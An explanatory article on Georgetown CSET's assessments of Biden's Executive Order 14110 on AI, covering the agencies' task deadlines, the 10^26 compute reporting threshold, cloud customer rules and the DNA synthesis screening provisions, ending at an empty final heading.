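# Georgetown CSET's assessments of Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI

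## The order, and how CSET charted its tasks and deadlines

Executive Order 14110 gave US federal agencies more than 100 tasks concerning the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), most of them due within a year. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a table of those tasks (the "tracker"), along with explanations of the main provisions and comments on how the agencies were carrying them out.

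### What the order could and could not do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to set agencies' priorities, give them deadlines and tell them how to use powers they already hold. It cannot supply money or powers that Congress has not granted, and any later president can revoke it. The closing section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) makes the work "subject to the availability of appropriations" and creates no right that a private party could enforce against the government in court. An agency that missed a deadline answered to the White House, but the order gave nobody grounds to sue over it. *Action on AI*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, also notes that agencies were to act within existing resources and authorities.

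The order gave the National Science Foundation, for example, 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers. A government task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full version. CSET noted in policy.ai, its AI policy newsletter, that Congress would have to provide that money.

Private companies were harder to regulate, because a president needs a statute to impose duties on them. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for rules on the foreign customers of US cloud companies. For laboratories that buy custom DNA, he made federal research money conditional on buying from suppliers that screen their orders. Independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission fall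 outside the order's definition of an "agency", and Biden only encouraged them to act, mostly without a deadline.

### Eight principles and the agencies behind them

Section 2 of the order sets out eight principles, and sections 4 to 11 each turn one of them into tasks. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) tabulated the tasks in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, written for the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

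| Section | Principle | Examples of tasks | Tasks counted by Harris and Jaikaran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | Testing guidelines, developers' reports, risks to critical infrastructure, DNA screening, labels for AI-made content | 27 |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | Visas for AI specialists, research computing, patent guidance | 21 |
| 6 | Support for workers | Report on AI's effects on the labour market, principles for employers | 4 |
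| 7 | Equity and civil rights | Report on AI in criminal justice, guidance on tenant screening | 9 |
| 8 | Protection of consumers, patients, passengers and students | Health task force, resources for schools | 9 |
| 9 | Privacy | Review of personal data that agencies buy, guidelines on privacy technology | 6 |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | Rules for agencies, Chief AI Officers, hiring | 29 |
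| 11 | Leadership abroad | Plan for global technical standards | 6 |

Section 12 created a White House AI Council to keep this work on schedule. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and 28 other officials were members, including the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The order spread its tasks widely but unevenly. More than 50 federal bodies led at least one task, according to *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bodies inside the Executive Office of the President had 25 tasks, 12 of which belonged to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies use AI. The Department of Commerce had 24, shared among several of its parts, including the patent office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which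 writes technical standards. The Department of Homeland Security, the Office of Personnel Management and the State Department also had long lists. Another 13 tasks fell to all agencies or to a group whose members the order does not name, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research.

### CSET and its publications on the order

CSET was founded in early 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how emerging technologies affect national and international security. A grant agreement with its main funder brought total funding above $100 million. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier left for technology and security posts in Biden's White House.

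Its main publications on the order, by date:

- November 2023: the tracker, which CSET launched with a post by Tessa Baker, its director of communications.
- November 2023: Baker's post on Section 4, *Ensuring Safe and Secure AI*.
- November 2023: a post by Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram on DNA screening and biological risk, part of the same series, CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*.
- November 16, 2023: a summary of the order in policy.ai.
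- December 5, 2023: a formal comment to OMB on its draft rules for agencies, which CSET published as Baker (2023), *Comment on OMB RFC on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*.
- January 31, 2024: a panel on the first 90 days, CSET's *AI Executive Order Report Card*.
- February 2, 2024: a response to NIST's request for information on its tasks under the order.
- May 3, 2024: the tracker's last data update, the date that also stands on its landing page, by Kinoshita, Koslosky and Baker (2024), *The Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*.
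- June 6, 2024: a webinar on the biosecurity tasks after 180 days, CSET's *Assessing the AIxBio Policy Landscape*, with a written account afterwards.

CSET also commented on a proposed Homeland Security rule about H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. These items do not all carry the same authority. CSET submitted the formal comments in its own name, while the newsletter summarises news, and researchers such as Helen Toner, Lauren Kahn and Heather Frase gave their own expert views in op-eds and press interviews.

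### How the tracker worked

CSET built the tracker from the full text of the order. Its researchers pulled out the key provisions with a deadline, which usually begin with a phrase such as "within 90 days of the date of this order". For each, they recorded the lead body under "Who is Responsible?" and any supporting bodies under "With Support from?". They counted the deadlines from October 30, 2023. Readers could view the tracker as a grid or a calendar.

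Section 4.1(a), for example, calls for guidelines for developing and deploying safe AI, including a companion for generative AI to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It also calls for guidelines for red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is responsible for the task. The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and any other agency the Secretary thinks relevant provide support, and the National Science Foundation helps with test environments. The time limit is 270 days from October 30, 2023, which makes the deadline July 26, 2024. Harris and Jaikaran arrived at the same date, but they listed NIST as the lead and its parent department, Commerce, as a supporter, so filling in the "responsible" column involves some judgment.

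Some deadlines in the order can't be worked out this way because the clock starts only when an agency finishes an earlier task. The longest chain of such deadlines concerns AI-made content. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods for labelling and detecting it, then 180 days to write guidance. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If both used all the time allowed, the last step would have been due on June 21, 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

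CSET listed requests for public input in a separate table and counted at least four. Those in the order's text include a Labor Department request about occupations short of US workers, an OMB request about privacy assessments, a Commerce Department consultation on models whose weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs) are widely available, and a Transportation Department consultation on AI in transport. The Labor Department's request was due after only 45 days.

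Published totals for the order's tasks differ, mostly because people counted different things. Baker wrote of "100+ provisions with deadlines", which is consistent with Stanford HAI's count of 150 requirements, 108 of them with deadlines. Harris and Jaikaran wrote of more than 100 actions; their section totals add up to 111, including eleven entries for which they give no date. The trade publication MeriTalk reported "nearly 150 specific actions" in January 2024, in line with the Stanford total. CSET's newsletter referred to "hundreds of provisions" without explaining what counted as one. The totals also depend on how finely the text is divided. Harris and Jaikaran treat Section 4.1(a) as a single entry, though it contains five lettered pieces of work.

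CSET followed provisions with dates, which made the tracker easy to check but left out undated tasks. For example, the order sets no date for creating an AI Safety and Security Board to advise Homeland Security, so a list of deadlines omits it. Following dated provisions may also make the government's record look slightly better than it was. In earlier work on AI orders, the Stanford researchers had found that agencies carried out, or at least verifiably carried out, a considerably higher share of dated requirements than undated ones.

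The larger limitation is that the tracker's updates stopped on May 3, 2024, six days after the 180-day deadlines of April 27. Its data therefore cannot show what happened to the tasks due after 240, 270 or 365 days. Harris and Jaikaran's tables list eleven entries due on July 26, 2024 alone, including NIST's guidelines. In its account of the June webinar, CSET still referred readers to the tracker for progress on other provisions.

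### First reactions in November 2023

Baker's post on Section 4 gives CSET's earliest substantial reaction to the order. CSET presented the observations as initial reactions drawn from internal discussions, and said they did not necessarily represent its view as an organisation.

CSET staff called the timelines "really aggressive". They had the impression that the administration wanted to start acting rather than wait for Congress, and they approved of that, but they doubted that agencies could meet the milestones, especially without additional funding. "If any of it gets done, it will be an accomplishment," Baker wrote, adding that setting out a vision was itself a critical first step. That remark sets such a low bar that it is almost impossible to prove wrong. The claim that the schedule was tight has better support. By Stanford HAI's count, 94 percent of the dated requirements fell due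 within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days, with ten due before the end of 2023. The Stanford researchers also suggested that many of the tasks may already have been under way when Biden signed the order, which would make the deadlines less worrying. Or the White House may have been hurrying to finish before the end of Biden's first term, since a new president could revoke the order.

CSET soon raised its staff's worry about timing as an organisation. In its formal comment to OMB on December 5, CSET (2023) wrote that it suspected agencies would have to move funds or give existing work lower priority to meet the "aggressive timelines" of the order and of OMB's draft rules. At a House hearing that month, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a subcommittee on government technology, also said she was "a little skeptical" that agencies would meet the deadlines, given their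 record.

The post was more specific about NIST. CSET staff had worked closely with the AI Risk Management Framework, commenting on an early version and building tools to help developers apply it, and they welcomed its larger role. They thought NIST probably needed more people and money, because the order mentioned it in at least six provisions and other agencies would rely on it for many more. The order's text confirms the count of six. Four provisions require Commerce to act through NIST's director on safety guidelines, technical standards for DNA screening, guidelines on privacy protection, and tools to help agencies manage the risks of their own AI. Two more, on labelling official content and on a playbook for AI in developing countries, require other agencies to consult or coordinate with NIST. None of the six provides new money, and the order's closing section prevents them from doing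 so.

Baker's post also warned against too narrow a view of risk. Staff thought attention to cybersecurity and biosecurity was vital, but the government needed information on the widest possible range of harms to notice new ones. The post said recent debate had focused on chatbots that might help a terrorist build a bioweapon, but the risks from AI were "much more diverse than just these threats that might go boom". This criticism fits Section 4 better than the order as a whole, since sections 6 to 9 deal with workers, discrimination, consumers and privacy. Section 4's instruction to develop ways of evaluating harmful AI capabilities gives only cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples, although other parts of the section cover the electric grid, banks and faked images.

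In the post, CSET's staff were most enthusiastic about a plan to use AI in cyber defence. Section 4.3(b) gave the Defense Department (for national security systems) and Homeland Security (for other government systems) 180 days each to complete a pilot in which AI tools, such as large language models, would help find and fix vulnerabilities in government software and networks. The staff were "excited to see this" and expected both departments to learn a lot. The post referred readers to four reports CSET had published on the subject between 2021 and 2023. The departments' reports on the pilots, which had to describe the vulnerabilities they had found and fixed, were due on July 26, 2024, almost three months after CSET last updated the tracker.

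## Which AI models and computing clusters had to be reported

Section 4.2 contained the order's most direct demands on private AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies had to report if they were developing the most capable models or intended to, as did anyone who owned or was acquiring a very large computing cluster.

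### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The order calls the models in question "dual-use foundation models". The White House defines such a model as one that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data instead of relying on human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

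Companies had to report on these matters and keep the information current:

- Training: what they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the process against sophisticated attackers.
- Model weights: who owned and held them, and what physical and digital security surrounded them.
- Red-teaming: how the model performed in tests based on NIST's guidance, and what the company had done to make it safer.

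Until NIST issued that guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 did not require models to pass any test or developers to get approval before releasing them.

The rule for clusters covered individuals and organisations of any kind as well as companies. They had to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had.

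### The thresholds in numbers

The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, in consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definition regularly. Until it did, interim thresholds applied. A model had to be reported if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, which could cover specialised biological design tools. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

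The model figures measure a total amount of work and the cluster figure measures a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a time. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would need:

- for the general threshold, 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days;
- for the biological threshold, 10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

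Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of full speed, for instance, a cluster just large enough to be reported would take about 29 days to reach the general reporting threshold for models, and about 42 minutes to reach the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The cluster threshold was high for 2023. An H100, the Nvidia chip that AI companies were then buying in bulk, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training, so a reportable cluster needed about 100,000 of them. A cluster of that size is much less remarkable now. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At full speed, that data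 centre could perform 10^26 operations in under 19 hours.

### CSET's objection, and its earlier case for compute

In the November 2023 post on Section 4, CSET staff objected that a compute threshold would cover models beyond the current cutting edge rather than models above a given level of risk. They knew of no company or model that met the 10^26 threshold, but thought "risky" models probably existed below it. CSET's newsletter also reported that no current system was thought to meet the threshold and that administration officials expected the next generation to do so.

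The objection applies more to the interim figures than to the definition, which does depend on risk. A model could fit every part of the definition and still go unreported because its developer had used only half the threshold amount of computing. CSET's staff wanted Commerce to work out what it was looking for and to consider other factors, such as a model's results on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) or how much society depended on it. They also wanted the office receiving the reports to have the resources to evaluate them, a concern they also had about NIST.

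Just before Biden signed the order, CSET had published a longer paper on the problem, *Regulating the AI Frontier* (October 2023). Helen Toner, CSET's director of strategy and then a board member of OpenAI's non-profit, wrote it with Timothy Fist of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research group. The paper drew on workshops the two centres had held that summer. Toner and Fist distinguished models at or beyond the cutting edge from models above a set level of riskiness, and thought it was more feasible to regulate the first group. They reasoned that nobody knew how the most advanced general-purpose models would develop, so governments should begin by learning more about them. In November, CSET's staff thus presented as a drawback something close to what Toner and Fist had recommended in October. Neither text states an official CSET position, so the centre did not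 contradict itself, but the post's criticism seems less decisive in light of the paper.

Toner and Fist gave several reasons for using compute. For a given type of model, more training compute strongly correlates with greater capability. Regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. A high threshold also spares small developers, since the most compute-intensive models already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Still, they did not expect compute to be enough on its own. New methods might need less of it, and companies would have a reason to count it in ways that keep them under the threshold, just as people split up bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. The possible extra criteria they listed included benchmark results and integration into society, the two factors that CSET's staff named a month later.

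A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but benchmark results require a trained model, and society cannot come to depend on a model before its release. The order asked for reports on planned training, so it needed a trigger that a company could check in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute on similar grounds, as an objective measure that allows early intervention, but acknowledges that it is an indirect proxy for risk and that any fixed figure soon goes out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats compute as an "initial filter".

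Section 4.2 can be read as using compute as a filter to determine who had to report, and red-teaming results to give the government evidence about risk. But the filter misses any dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. CSET's objection is therefore a good argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against using it as a first step.

### What later models show

Staff were right that the threshold lay beyond existing models, and it stayed there while the order was in force. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model estimated to exceed 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch AI's table from around the middle of that year lists 33 models above 10^25. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and more speculatively Anthropic's Claude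 Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above the order's threshold, but several others have no numerical estimate. The reporting duty could still have applied earlier, because it covered planned training as well as finished models.

The number has probably grown quickly since. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold. Because training compute grows about fivefold a year, a fixed threshold that was beyond the frontier in 2023 eventually covers models well behind it. CSET's description of the threshold was accurate when it appeared, but would have become outdated unless Commerce regularly updated the threshold.

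Models trained with less compute are the best evidence for the objection. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, needed less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on large amounts of data. The mid-2025 table puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, so both models would fall below the threshold. But that estimate is rough. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from benchmark scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and a comment on the forum post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* implies a figure for GPT-4.5 several times higher, above 10^26. With mandatory reports, at least the government would have known whether the models crossed the threshold.

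The same comment estimates that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, fall much further below the threshold. Each took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, by its estimate. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) described DeepSeek R1 as closing in on American frontier models released only months earlier.

High compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that xAI had pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, but that Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he said.

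The thresholds also did not count the computing a model uses after training, when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. Even if the real saving is much smaller, developers can build very capable models this way without crossing a training threshold.

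Models behind the frontier also matter for the risks in the order's definition. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. A rule that covered only the most advanced models would do little about a dangerous ability once it reached open-weight models half a year later.

### Cloud customers and foreign resellers

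Because foreign developers can rent American computers instead of buying them, the order told Commerce to propose rules for US cloud companies under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own test, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the speed and networking thresholds. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report such customers to the US provider, which would pass the reports on to Commerce.

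Commerce had 180 days to propose a second, broader cloud rule requiring US providers to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of any foreign person who opened an account. Resellers would also have to keep records of customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and login IP addresses. Commerce could exempt particular resellers or types of account, for example if a reseller followed good security practice.

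In its post, CSET called customer identification a possible "tough pill to swallow" for firms and said the rule seemed more aggressive than many of its researchers had expected, particularly on resale abroad. Toner and Fist's paper helps explain the surprise. They had suggested "relatively lightweight" obligations, such as identity checks on users of very large quantities of compute, and warned that heavy rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips that would be harder to monitor. The order's identity check had no minimum amount of compute, so in principle it covered a foreign customer renting one small server. It also made American companies answerable for checks that other companies carried out abroad.

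*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the order assumed cloud providers could identify and report the relevant training, and treats that assumption as unverified.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries for the Commerce Department, began collecting information on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On September 11, BIS proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting regular, and it invited comments until October 11.

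Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a reportable activity or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions about training, security, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting an activity, a company would have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

| Condition | The order's interim figures | BIS's proposal |
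|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

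BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and acknowledged that the minimum was still above "all or virtually all models in use". The government thus agreed with CSET's factual point ten months after its post, but did not adopt its remedy. The proposed rule included no benchmark test and no measure of a model's place in society. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written by Omaar for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, repeated the complaint that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models. Lowering the threshold would not have captured every such model, because the proposed rule covered only US citizens and permanent residents, US companies and people located in the United States. DeepSeek's work in China would have fallen outside it at any level of compute.

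The legal basis was also disputed. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president collect information needed to administer the act, and the government had mostly used it for one-off studies of an industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using an emergency law for permanent reporting. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) found the objection reasonable as policy but legally weak, because the act defines "national defense" to include matters such as critical infrastructure. He also noted that no leading AI developer had opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted limits on what BIS could collect and how it could use the information.

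Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. BIS never made the rule final. AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists it as proposed, based on a copy from November 2024. In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had called for the rule, and CSET's newsletter noted the end of the reporting duty the next month. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could order similar surveys.

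### Later uses of the 10^26 figure

The executive order had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In its last week, the Biden administration used the same threshold in a new export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As CSET's newsletter explained in January 2025, the rule limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. It also restricted the transfer of model weights above the threshold to users abroad whom the US government did not trust, but exempted models with openly published weights.

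These restrictions did not last long either. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, Commerce began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to a law firm's briefing, Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 but withdrew it on March 13. The federal agenda had described that rule as rescinding parts of the Biden framework and preceding a simpler replacement. Commerce still opposed Biden's approach, and Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted a department statement from that month calling his framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

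The order's 10^26 threshold has lasted longer outside federal rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said it had "emerged as a standard" for extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses the order's figure of 10^26. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California.

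## The biosecurity provisions and CSET's review after 180 days

Section 4.4 of the order addressed the risk of people using AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, especially biological ones. It called for two studies of the danger and a rule on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. CSET research fellow Steph Batalis, a biochemist, and research analyst Vikram Venkatram explained these provisions in a November 2023 post for the center.

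CSET's analysts thought readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI. They thought its inclusion showed that the White House considered biological risk a major concern in AI safety. They drew the same conclusion from the order's lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data and its attention to biological weapons in several other places.

### Chatbots and biological design tools

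Batalis and Venkatram divided AI tools for biology into two types. Chatbots answer questions in ordinary language, and a malicious person might use one to gather information and make a plan. Batalis and Venkatram added that this risk had to be judged against those that already existed without AI. Biological design tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, help researchers understand and engineer biological molecules, but someone could misuse them to design a toxin or pathogen.

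In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins argues that language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a biological weapon, while some biological models could also make the worst possible weapon more harmful. She adds that the distinction between the two kinds of model is blurring because language models can now operate biological models directly. The largest biological model she lists, Evo 2, took 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, more than 20 times the order's reporting threshold for such models. It was released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

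### The two studies

The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days, until April 27, 2024, to evaluate how AI could help people make or counter CBRN weapons. The Secretary had to consult experts from the Energy Department, AI companies, universities and outside testing groups, then tell the president which types of model posed a risk and recommend ways to regulate or oversee them.

The Secretary of Defense had 120 days, until February 27, 2024, to sign a contract for a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private non-profit institutions that advise the government. The study was to cover generative models trained on biological data, ways AI could reduce biological risk, and the security implications of training models on data the government owns or pays for. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) sets a deadline for the contract but none for the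 study, so the Defense Department could comply long before the Academies had any findings.

Batalis and Venkatram asked how the experts would measure risk with and without AI. The government already limited research that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous, but they thought its rules did not adequately define a worrying level of risk. They also asked whether biologists from outside the weapons field would have a say, and whether anyone would weigh the medical benefits of access to large government datasets against the security concerns. They had some reason to ask, because although the order told the Academies to consider how AI could reduce biosecurity risks, on government data it mentioned only national security and ways to limit the risks.

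### The screening rule

Laboratories routinely order custom strands of DNA or RNA, known as synthetic nucleic acids, from commercial suppliers. A few of these sequences could help a malicious buyer make a toxin or a dangerous virus, so many companies screen the order and the customer. Before Executive Order 14110, screening in the US was voluntary. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had recommended a procedure in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Most commercial providers had committed to screening by joining an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Biosecurity experts had been recommending mandatory screening for nearly two decades.

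Section 4.4(b) set out the work in steps:

1. By April 27, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a screening framework, with ways to identify "sequences of concern", check customers and report worrying orders.
2. By the same date, NIST had to start working with industry on technical specifications and best practices.
3. Within 180 days of the framework, agencies that fund life-sciences research had to make it a condition of funding that researchers buy only from providers or manufacturers that followed it.
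4. Also within 180 days of the framework, Homeland Security had to develop a way to stress-test the screening. It would then report on the results every year.

Batalis and Venkatram were "particularly excited" about the requirement, but had questions about how it would work. They asked which sequences the framework would list and who would choose them, since any list was likely to be incomplete, and whether the government would update the framework as technology changed and stress tests revealed weaknesses. They also asked whether it would apply to benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, as the 2023 HHS guidance had recommended.

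Another question was how companies could influence the framework while OSTP was still writing it, since the framework and the consultation with industry had the same deadline. The order's wording suggests that companies were not expected to have much influence at that stage. NIST only had to begin its consultation within 180 days, and it was supposed to use the framework as a starting point. That left industry more room to shape the technical standards than the framework. Batalis and Venkatram's follow-up question, whether agencies would accept feedback after the framework was finished, was therefore more important.

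Their main criticism was that the rule, as a condition on federal research money, would cover most biological research but miss a lone malicious buyer who had no such money or did not use it for the purchase. To cover that buyer, they wrote, Congress would have to require universal screening. This was a sound reading of what an executive order can do. In practice the gap was somewhat smaller because most providers already screened voluntarily, though nothing required them to continue or the others to start.

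### What agencies had delivered by June 2024

Venkatram moderated CSET's panel on these provisions on June 6, 2024. Batalis was the only panelist from CSET. Matthew Walsh was a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins University and a fellow at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Sarah Carter ran the consultancy Science Policy Consulting and had previously worked at OSTP.

The agencies had largely kept to the schedule. The White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on April 29, two days after a Saturday deadline. Homeland Security delivered its report to the White House in April, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). According to the written account CSET published after the panel, the Defense Department had signed its contract, the Academies had chosen a committee that began meeting in June, and NIST was working on technical standards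 with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, reported for ABC News on April 29 that only selected excerpts of the Homeland Security report were public. The department released the full text on June 24, 18 days after the panel, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). In it, the department warned that wide access to advanced AI might help attackers plan and carry out CBRN attacks.

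The panelists therefore praised the decision to commission studies rather than anything the studies had found. Batalis took it as a sign that the administration knew "there are some things that are ready to implement" and others that needed more research. The panel also welcomed the screening requirement. Carter pointed to earlier efforts on screening: a 2015 report by the Venter Institute, a genomics research centre; a government research programme on the technical problems; and practices that DNA companies had adopted on their own. CSET's account called the rule the first actual US requirement for screening, though it was still a plan at that point because the funding agencies had until October 26, 2024 to adopt it.

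### What the panel found unresolved

All three panelists said that studies of AI and biological risk should compare what people can do with and without AI tools. Otherwise, a test in which someone completes a worrying task with a chatbot's help cannot show whether that person needed the help. Walsh said that each assessment method can answer only certain questions, so the government should first decide what it wanted to know and how it would use the results, for example to decide whether the public should have access to a tool. Carter said "it can't just be a risk kind of analysis", and the others agreed that assessments should also weigh AI's benefits for the life sciences.

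The panelists agreed that it is hard to define a sequence of concern for screening, because the risk depends on how someone uses the sequence and may not be obvious. Batalis said that where to draw the line is "a really big question". Walsh stressed that the government would have to keep updating its methods. Carter said that a significant share of flagged orders involve some check on the customer, but that "there's very few resources" on how to decide whether a buyer has a legitimate use for the sequence.

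Several of these points repeat questions that Batalis and Venkatram asked in November, but by June the framework had answered some of them. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the HHS preparedness office, confirms that the framework covered benchtop machines. The framework also scheduled a change to the definition of sequences of concern. According to the Center for Health Security's guide, a group of agencies was to review the definition before October 13, 2026, when a new one would apply. CSET's account still listed updating among the open problems, and a single scheduled revision was well short of the continual updating that Walsh had in mind.

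### The National Academies' findings

The Academies published their study in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order that called for it. In the press release, Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, summarised what the committee thought biological tools could then do:

- They could design toxins, but the harm would probably be local rather than epidemic.
- They might model some features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but scarce data and the complexity of biology limited them.
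- None could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so.

Making any such design in a laboratory also remained a major barrier.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) came close to the comparison that CSET's panelists had wanted. It focuses on the extra capability that AI provides, which the committee called "uplift". But the committee based its conclusions on a technical review of the tools, not on trials with users. It also concentrated on biological tools, so its findings are much less informative about chatbots, the other category in Batalis and Venkatram's distinction.

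Because the tools were changing fast, the committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies would watch for particular datasets and abilities and reassess the risk when one appeared. It treated new biological data as the earliest warning of a new ability. Its answer to the November 2023 question about government datasets largely favored openness. The committee said agencies should treat their biological databases as strategic assets, keep good records of where the data came from, and pay for more public data suited to AI. It also called for more research into better DNA screening methods.

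### The screening rule after the order

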